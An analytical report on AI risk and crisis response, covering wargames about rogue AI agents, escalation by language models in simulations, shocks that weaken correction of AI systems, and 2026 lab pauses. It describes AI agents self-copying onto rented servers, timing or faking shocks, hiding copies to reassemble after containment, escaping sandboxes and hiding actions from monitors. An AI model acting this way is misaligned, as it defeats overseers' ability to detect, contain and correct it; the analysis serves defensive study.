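RAND has tested how American officials and analysts might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario in four two-hour sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

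In all four runs, participants tried to work out who was responsible because their preferred response depended on it. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. For a terrorist attack, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. For an attack by a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread. They saw these options as mutually exclusive, since it would be very hard to mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation.

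Blaming the wrong state would therefore do harm beyond the damage from retaliation. If Washington confronted Beijing over an AI agent's attack, it would also lose the partner it most needed to stop the agent. Fear of further attacks would make this worse, since participants said that not knowing what might come next would push them to act more aggressively. They found some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

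The exercises are weak evidence of what a real government would do. Only 50 people took part, 33 of them analysts and 17 current or former government officials. The plot was scripted, so participants received the news about the agents in the second turn whatever they had recommended in the first. They could not start a war by mistake, and they all played Americans, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would react. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Still, the participants' reasoning fits the calculation above, and they had little reason to exaggerate how much they wanted to identify the culprit.

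In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. Some of them played China. One attendee, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these situations.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND Europe exercises in which there was less doubt about the culprits. In sessions of 15 to 20 people, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members dealing with criminals who used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely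 on the developer's own account of the model's risks. A government trying to convince a rival that an attack was an accident would also depend on the developer, which would hold most of the evidence.

### Language models in simulated crises

A government short of time might ask a language model what to do. One fictional scenario in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) begins with a collision between a Taiwanese patrol boat and an unmanned Chinese vessel. AI systems on each side interpret the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Researchers have used simulations to study whether language models would escalate like this.

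In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), language models played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. One of the starting scenarios involved a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases ordered nuclear strikes. Developers have long since replaced those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

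Kenneth Payne of King's College London found heavy escalation in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Some models reduced the level of violence under pressure, but none chose to give in or withdraw. These models are no longer the most capable.

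*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' simulated responses could be more aggressive than those of the human teams. The models' responses also changed very little when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests a model is a poor stand-in for a particular leader.

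These studies are a reason not to let a language model choose a response in a crisis. But they provide little evidence about blaming the wrong state, because the opponent's identity was clear in Payne's games. A model that escalates against a known enemy might still weigh evidence about an unknown one sensibly. Researchers could test this by giving models the first turn of the RAND scenario and varying how tense relations with China were beforehand.

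### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

An accident in the United States showed how quickly officials can suspect a foreign attack. On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since 11 September 2001. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air.

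Ma (2026), in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*, reports that the government activated the White House Situation Room and that the FBI sent people to FAA facilities. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a call out of concern about a foreign cyberattack. They had reason to be concerned, because there had been so many cyberattacks in October that people called it "Black October", and Iran had threatened to retaliate online for the US war against it.

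In public, officials were more cautious. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that day he had seen no indication of an attack, but he did not rule one out, according to Rediff (2026). Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) quotes Mullin as saying that many people were "making that jump". Duffy blamed outdated technology. The FAA later said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed older equipment. The traffic may have come from two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas, and the contractor L3Harris had been installing a router at the Arkansas site. By the next day, officials had concluded that no foreign actor was involved, but they still didn't know whether the router or its installation was at fault.

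Suspicion returned when more systems failed over the following days, including an internal NSA network. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). In *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford told the Los Angeles Times that it seemed very unlikely a common agent was behind the failures, but that nobody could rule it out. *NSA’s internal communications system goes down* (Richman and Worcester, 2026) reports that Mullin relayed an unnamed industry expert's theory that AI systems were rewriting code too fast for older programs.

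The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP that someone had found with AI the month before. If he was right, defenders caused what looked like an attack by repairing systems in a hurry. AI would have contributed by helping to find the flaw, without any agent misbehaving.

The ground stop only modestly supports the theory of catalytic escalation. Officials considered a foreign attack within hours, dismissed it within a day, and publicly accused no state. They could dismiss it quickly because the failing equipment was on American soil. The network recovered once L3Harris had blocked traffic from the two suspect sites, which was good evidence of a local fault. Investigators would have no such simple test for an intrusion through foreign servers. There was also no standoff with an obvious suspect. Trump was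 about to travel to China for a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping, so the case can't show what the same officials would have concluded during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to force

The strongest evidence against the theory is that states rarely answer cyberattacks with force. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and the United States responded to NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

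Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, examined cyberattacks during the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found no discernible effect on battlefield events. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, surveyed Americans and found that they were less willing to support force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects.

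Slow attribution may partly explain victims' past restraint. The US and British governments took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, by which time nobody expected an immediate military response. Attackers have also tended to choose operations they don't expect to start a war. Victims' restraint may therefore have depended partly on attackers' caution, which a misaligned agent wouldn't necessarily share.

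The historical cases also differ from the most worrying scenarios. Few cyberattacks are known to have killed anyone, let alone 26 people in one city, and no intruder is publicly known to have disabled a nuclear-armed state's missile-warning system during a standoff. The record is good reason to think that an ordinary intrusion would not lead to war even if the victim blamed the wrong state. It is much weaker evidence about intrusions that kill many people or disable a warning system in a crisis, which probably account for most of the risk from catalytic escalation.

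### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

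Neither text defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will sit at each end of the hotline. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

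The channel seems to have made little visible progress since. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. As of late November, the governments had apparently not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call.

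Even a working channel can't make a denial convincing. A guilty government would deny an attack about as readily as an innocent one, so a bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the estimate of who was responsible. Logs that the other side can check against its own records would be stronger evidence. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion would be the strongest, because a state that had ordered a secret attack would have little reason to announce it.

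A government can give such a warning only after it learns about the incident from the company whose agent caused it. If the company were as slow as OpenAI was in notifying Australia, the crisis could be over long before the government knew. The line between the two governments must also still work, and participants in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Finally, the other government must take the call. China's defence minister declined one from his US counterpart in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

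## Shocks that weaken the ability to correct AI systems

A pandemic, a long collapse of the power grid, or even a crisis that ends without a nuclear exchange can leave people less able to deal with a misaligned AI system. These shocks matter even if AI played no part in them, because people fix many AI faults only after deployment, and those fixes require staff, working communications and trust.

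Suppose AI agents manage medicine deliveries across a large country. Maintenance keeps interrupting their work, so they have begun storing copies of themselves on rented servers without being told to. In an ordinary year, an accountant notices an odd server bill. Engineers diagnose the cause, a manager decides to take the agents offline for a week, and the company coordinates with its cloud providers to act on the same day. They shut down every copy, and the developer repairs the model. A society's correction capacity is its ability to complete these five steps: notice, diagnose, decide, coordinate, and shut down or repair.

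### How a shock damages each step

Suppose that during a severe pandemic, the accountant who usually checks the bills is ill, and her replacement sees hundreds of odd ones because every department is improvising. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* points out that a major cyber incident is hard to tell from a routine one in its early stages. During a shock, staff have many more routine incidents to sort through.

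The problem is harder to diagnose because the engineers familiar with the agents are sick or busy elsewhere. Mistrust also makes wrong explanations seem more plausible. If a rival state has been threatening the country, investigators may mistake the rented servers for a foreign operation, much as American officials first suspected that a cyberattack had caused the ground stop of November 2026.

The decision to shut the agents down becomes harder because they are now doing the work of dispatchers who have fallen ill, and a week without them could cost lives. Emergency powers might help, since one official could order a shutdown without waiting for a board or a court. But the same official could also order hospitals to keep using the agents and ignore anyone who objects. Some emergency measures also outlast the emergency. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites research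 on how pandemic-era surveillance sped up the adoption of AI-driven monitoring.

Coordination depends on companies and governments, but borders may have closed or these groups may have stopped answering each other. A war would disrupt coordination more than a pandemic would, because some of the servers might be in enemy territory.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which cuts a system off from the computers, networks, robots, factories and power it depends on, from neutralization, which removes what is left of it. Neutralization requires technicians who can reach the data centres and enough time to find every copy of the system. If people reconnect the network after containment alone, the threat may return at nearly its former size, yet a population short of food and medicine will press for reconnection. Drastic containment is also a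 shock in itself. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of power and production would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so society would be much weaker if a second incident followed soon afterwards.

### Five steps in sequence

If the five steps are independent and each succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed 33% of the time. A fairly small loss at every step therefore raises the chance that correction fails from 41% to 67%.

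Engineers routinely calculate the reliability of machines this way. Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010) adapted these methods to emergency services in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, and showed how to draw data on past performance from the reports that responders write after real incidents. There are too few such reports on AI incidents, let alone AI incidents during disasters, to estimate the five probabilities, so the figures here are only illustrative.

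The five steps are probably not independent, mainly because a single shock affects them all at once. Suppose three quarters of incidents happen in normal conditions, where each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one quarter happen during a shock, where each succeeds 35% of the time. Each step still succeeds 80% of the time on average, but all five succeed together in 58% of incidents, almost all of them in normal conditions. During a shock, all five succeed in only about one in 190 incidents. Multiplying the averages as if the steps were independent gives 33%, which is too low for incidents overall and far too high for incidents during a shock.

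The steps also affect each other. If the accountant notices the bill three months late, the agents have three more months to spread, and the shutdown is less likely to reach every copy. But people can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the agents don't learn from the failed ones.

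An automatic cut-off can also reduce the number of steps needed to correct an AI system, because it only has to detect a problem and disconnect the system. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, both succeed 64% of the time. Gruetzemacher compares these circuit breakers to the rules that halt stock trading in a crash and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They would be especially useful when the people who should meet and decide can't be reached. The drawback is false alarms, which do more harm as hospitals and power companies come to depend on the AI system.

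### Risk factors and double catastrophes

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the philosopher describes an existential risk factor as something that raises the total risk of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could destroy humanity's future directly. Ord measures a factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He guesses that removing all possibility of war between great powers would cut existential risk over the next century by about a tenth, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total at one in six, so this is about 1.7 percentage points. Ord adds that the figures for different factors overlap, as they do for smoking and asbestos, so they need not sum to the total risk.

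Ord's figure of 1.7 points includes both war's direct harm and its effect on other dangers. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of 0.05% to 2% for existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. At the low end of that range, nearly all of Ord's 1.7 points would come from war's effect on other dangers, while at the high end direct harm alone could account for all of them. Both estimates are only informed guesses, so how much war weakens the handling of AI in particular remains uncertain.

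Ord is sceptical of scenarios that need two separate disasters. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Rare shocks also add little to the average risk that the five steps fail to correct an AI system. Suppose one year in twenty is a shock year, in which each step succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%. The chance that correction fails, averaged over all years, rises only from 41% to 42.3%.

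However, Ord accepts that the argument weakens if the disasters are correlated. He also suggests that a common, moderate strain could matter more than a rare disaster if it raises one of the larger risks. For example, a 1-in-20 chance of multiplying a 1-in-10,000 risk by ten adds about 0.0045 percentage points of risk. A strain that is certain to occur and raises a risk from 5% to 5.5% adds 0.5 points, more than a hundred times as much. By this reasoning, years of ordinary hostility that keep governments from working together on AI might do more harm than a small chance of a terrible pandemic.

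*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how one disaster can cause a second. In its example, humanity offsets global warming by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep spraying. Everyone has a strong reason to continue, but a pandemic or nuclear war destroys the ability to do it. Temperatures then rise by roughly 2°C per decade, ten times the rate when the paper was written. The survivors have already lost trade, fuel and climate science, and may not know which crops to plant. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but they think the survivors might instead adapt and rebuild.

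AI systems that are safe only while people supervise them have a similar weakness. The longer supervision works, the more tasks people hand over, and the more harm the systems can do if it lapses. Spraying likewise allows greenhouse gases to build up, so temperatures rise faster when it stops. Baum and colleagues conclude that their scenario strengthens the case for cutting emissions, which would leave less warming for the particles to offset. The nearest equivalent for AI is to design systems that stop when supervision stops. Gruetzemacher recommends this approach for circuit breakers, which should disconnect the system if the breakers themselves fail. The comparison is imperfect, since a shock that destroys data centres may also disable the AI but would not stop the warming.

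### Slow erosion before the final blow

The weakening can come from many small shocks rather than one large event. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes an existential catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until an event it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

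Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use hacked household devices against power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

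This erosion would damage all five steps of correction without any single disaster. Officials who no longer believe video or log files can't easily diagnose a fault, and citizens who distrust the government may refuse an order to disconnect. But the thought experiment explains how a society might become fragile better than it explains why the society would never recover. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to locate the threshold beyond which a small push would cause collapse, so it is hard to tell a society close to that point from one going through temporary difficulties.

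In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" in which a capable AI system already has, or could get, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or a malfunction would then trigger it. They think economic and strategic pressures make it implausible that society will avoid this state, so they recommend several layers of safeguards. A shock could bring the state about sooner, because hospitals and ministries left short of staff will give AI systems permissions they would previously have refused.

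### Chance shocks and chosen moments

An AI system needs less capability to do enormous damage when a shock has weakened the defences against it. It may then not need to be the kind of system that discussions of AI takeover often assume, one that could defeat humanity at its strongest. In the naval standoff, a single intrusion was enough to start a war. Similarly, a system trying to cause mass death by disease might ordinarily have to create a new pathogen, but during a pandemic it might come close by corrupting the records hospitals use to locate vaccines.

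Ord's objection to double disasters is strongest when the shock happens by chance, independently of the AI system's behaviour. Even then, a shock and an AI failure may not coincide purely by chance, because the shock puts AI systems into conditions unlike those of their training, which may expose hidden faults. Paul Christiano has described many systems failing together in such a vulnerable period.

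A system that chose when to act would create a much stronger correlation. In the earlier example, correction fails 42% of the time against a system that acts in a random year, but 67% of the time against one that waits for a shock year. However, a system that waits may be replaced before a shock year comes. If each year has a 5% chance of being a shock year, a system in use for two years has about a 10% chance of encountering one, compared with 40% for a system in use for ten. Frequent replacement therefore limits this strategy, unless copies survive outside the developer's reach. Gruetzemacher warns that a system expecting replacement might take large risks early instead. Those risks would at least tend to come in a normal year, when correction works better.

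A system might also cause the shock itself, for instance by faking an attack from a rival state. It would not have to wait for a shock, but it would attract investigators and could destroy the power and computers it needs. If a system blacked out a country on its own and then exploited the confusion, this would not be a combined scenario, because misalignment would be the only cause. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have timed its actions to a disaster or tried to cause one.

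### Gaps in preparedness

Correction is unreliable even without a shock. A 2025 RAND study of preparedness for loss-of-control incidents found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing them and did not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

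The study also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a manager who discovered the copied agents would have no rule for when to call the government. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain a system, and containment could fail altogether if the system controlled significant resources before anyone noticed. RAND recommended regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and possibly mandatory reporting of incidents.

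Governments have since made some progress, including the American guidance of October 2026, which at least defines a control incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China had acted earlier, listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025. But listing emergencies separately does not by itself prepare anyone for two at once. A useful exercise would start with a third of the responders absent and the usual phone lines down.

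Gruetzemacher would also invest in food supplies, medicine production and backup power. These would help in any disaster, and they would make it easier to order a shutdown, because leaders are more likely to disconnect a dangerous system if they know people can live without it for a while.

### Recovery and an active adversary

History gives some reason to doubt that shocks do lasting damage to the ability to correct AI systems. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza nor the Second World War would have been large enough to end a broad international spraying programme, because the United States and other industrial countries kept much of their technological capacity. Governments founded the League of Nations after the first war and the United Nations after the second. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supported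 the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

Longer records are harder to interpret. Ord notes that humanity has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years. This may be partly because people are resilient, but it may equally be because very large asteroids and eruptions are rare. In that case, the record is weak evidence of how people would cope with a disaster they caused.

Whether this record applies to AI depends partly on whether the system resists. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast for people to follow or people slowly become too dependent on them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the response. Like an earthquake or a flood, the first kind doesn't adapt to what people do, so a damaged society can often recover first and make repairs afterwards. An adversarial system could use the recovery period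 to entrench itself. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles the system once people relax their containment measures, though nobody has seen an AI system do this.

A misaligned system that survived a shock would gain from every data centre, power line and network that people rebuilt, unless they had first found and removed its copies. Societies have recovered while fighting human enemies, who also adapt, but a human enemy may gain nothing from the recovery. When the Soviet Union moved more than a thousand factories east in 1941, the advancing German army got no use from them, and the Soviet Union went on to outproduce Germany in tanks and aircraft.

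## How one risk can reduce another

A shock that leaves people less able to correct AI systems can also stop the development of a dangerous one. If a war destroys the data centre where a company was about to train a misaligned model, that model will never exist. Effects like this make total risk lower than separate estimates suggest, so an assessment should include them as well as the interactions that raise risk.

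### Competing risks

Statisticians call events competing risks if whichever happens first prevents or delays the others. A patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70, so a cure for heart disease would increase the number of cancer deaths without making anyone more prone to cancer.

The simplest model gives each event a constant hazard, meaning a fixed rate per year at which it occurs if nothing has happened yet. Call the two hazards a and b. The chance that neither event has occurred by time t is e^(−(a+b)t), so the chance that at least one has occurred is 1 − e^(−(a+b)t). The event with hazard a comes first in a fraction a/(a+b) of those cases. Multiplying the two gives the chance that it comes first within time t:

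P(a first) = a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

In an invented case, catastrophic misalignment has a hazard of 2% a year and a war that ends AI development has a hazard of 1% a year. Over 30 years, misalignment alone would have a 45% chance and the war alone a 26% chance, which add up to 71%. With both hazards present, the chance that either occurs is only 59%. Misalignment comes first in just under 40% of futures and war in just under 20%. The 12-point difference arises because adding the separate chances double-counts futures in which both events would have happened if the first had not prevented the second.

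Removing the war raises the chance of catastrophic misalignment from 40% to 45%, because AI development continues in the futures where war would have stopped it. But if the war is itself a catastrophe, removing it lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 59% to 45%. If people would recover from the war, removing it raises the risk of catastrophe, provided nothing else changes. Peace would probably change other things, though, including how hastily states deploy AI. If it cut the misalignment hazard from 2% to below about 1.7% a year, catastrophe would be less likely without the war.

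Another assumption in the model is that the war ends AI development for good, which few shocks would do. If development instead stops now for ten years and then resumes with the same hazard, the risk after 30 years is 33% rather than 45%, but it reaches 45% ten years later and keeps rising. A delay gives lasting protection only if people use it to make later systems safer. If researchers halved the hazard during those ten years, the risk would be 18% after 30 years and 26% after 40.

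### What a war would destroy

A war could slow AI development by destroying chips, electricity supplies and the supply chains behind both. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war over the island could stop production for years. Large data centres would also be vulnerable, because they are hard to hide and need power equipment that takes a long time to replace.

A war that destroys chips and chip factories protects against AI systems that nobody has trained yet, but much less against those already in use. A company that can no longer train a successor can still run its existing model on the surviving chips, while its staff are less able to notice a fault. A government at war might also seize those chips for military AI. War can speed up a dangerous technology even as it destroys factories. During the Second World War, fear of a German bomb led the United States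 to build the first atomic weapons in about three years. A war over AI might speed up AI development in the same way if at least one side kept its supply of chips.

### The alignment–misuse tradeoff

Misalignment may limit misuse, a possibility that the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung examine in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They present it as a dilemma about AGI, which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. The argument has four premises:

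1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably try to do so, because power and resources help with almost any goal.
3. An aligned AGI would do what the people controlling it want, and some of them might want to dominate everyone else.
4. People could not carry out such a plan with an AGI that is not sufficiently aligned, because it would not reliably follow their plan.

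If all four hold, better alignment lowers the risk that AI takes over and raises the risk that a few people do.

Critics dispute the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek to dominate. One objection is that extreme power is seldom much more useful than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this may be true of limited goals, such as having fun tonight, but not of open-ended ones, such as maximizing pleasure. Another objection is that an AGI might act on learned habits and not pursue any goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training selects useful habits, which could include seeking power, and that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan. They consider the claim about domination credible but not established.

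They also argue that alignment does not enable misuse by definition. If an AGI were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, its controllers would have no one outside that group to use it against. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a long plot for someone misusing it. Weak alignment might also fail to prevent a takeover yet still allow one catastrophic act of misuse. How far the tradeoff holds therefore depends on how developers align their systems in practice.

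| Technique | How it works | Assessment of misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Developers change a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | Raises it, because the same method can make a model dishonest or harmful |
| Learning from feedback | Developers train a model on ratings from people or another AI | Raises it, because a more helpful and honest model is more useful to malicious users; training against harmful answers helps, but users can get round it or cheaply undo it |
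| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct its goals | Raises it, because whoever controls the system can give it any goal |
| Robustness | The system behaves the same way under unusual or hostile inputs | Has no obvious direct path to misuse and may prevent some, but could make badly chosen goals harder to change |
| AI control | Developers limit the harm that a system could do even if it were misaligned | Looks promising, though hard to put into practice without other drawbacks |

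Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches may largely avoid the tradeoff between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse. These include robustness, control, systems with limited goals, and social measures such as outside risk assessments or checks on who is buying computing power. An autonomous AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but autonomy also makes misalignment more dangerous. They don't advise developers to abandon alignment, which may be worth having even if it makes misuse somewhat easier.

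For systems well below AGI, unreliability is a weak defence against misuse. Claude invented login details, which hindered the spy group GTG-1002, but the group still broke into several organizations. The harm also depends on how a plan fails. A faulty toxin recipe may harm nobody, while malware that attacks systems outside its target list may do more damage than its user intended.

### Deterrence by sabotage

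The threat of conflict might restrain an AI race without any fighting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state whose rival is close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, because the rival might use the system to dominate others or might lose control of it. The state might begin with espionage and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the site. If every state expects this from its rivals, none can hope to win by racing, so all have a reason to hold back or negotiate.

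Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe major powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary use of AI.

The main objection is that the threat of sabotage could start a war. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, based on a guess about the rival's progress. It may strike early for fear of missing its chance. The rival could treat an attack on its power supply as an act of war. It might also mistake an ordinary accident or the actions of a runaway AI agent for sabotage.

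Sabotage could also fail to slow the race. Developers can hide their data centres or spread training over many sites, and a state that expects an attack may hurry to finish first. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges supports both sides of the argument. Iran did not go to war over the damage, but it replaced the centrifuges and later expanded its nuclear programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the states most likely to race for superintelligence.

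Using the invented hazards again, suppose the threat of sabotage halves the misalignment hazard from 2% to 1% a year. If it also raises the war hazard from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk over 30 years falls from 59% to 53%. If it raises the war hazard to 2.5%, the total rises to 65%. If both events are equally bad, deterrence helps only when it lowers the misalignment hazard by more than it raises the war hazard, and nobody has good evidence on the size of either effect.

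### A common threat

A shared danger can make rivals cooperate. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany, though their alliance broke down soon after they won. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The COVID-19 pandemic had the opposite effect on the United States and China, which blamed each other.

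Rivals would unite against a runaway AI system only if both believed that neither controlled it, which is why attribution mattered so much to the players in the "Robot Insurgency" exercises. The US–China channel for AI incidents might help the two governments establish that neither controls the system.

### Warning shots and the pauses of 2026

A warning shot is an incident that people can survive but that alarms them enough to change what they do. It lowers later risk only if people find its cause, fix it, and keep the fix in place after the fear has passed. Events in the summer of 2026 were a first test of Tan's prediction that warning shots will not slow an AI race.

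OpenAI responded within weeks of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run. It also extended automated monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity as a reason for slowing down, so the incident alone may not have been enough to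 prompt the slowdown.

Despite this caution, another escape followed. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified this.

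Anthropic's restraint owes less to any single incident. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and his first reason was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He announced further measures on 30 November. Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports his statement that no security incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety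 and security work, that more than 100 others will follow, and that he presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and when it will be ready. The company had already told investors about the delay in October, and it released two new models on 9 November. But the article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

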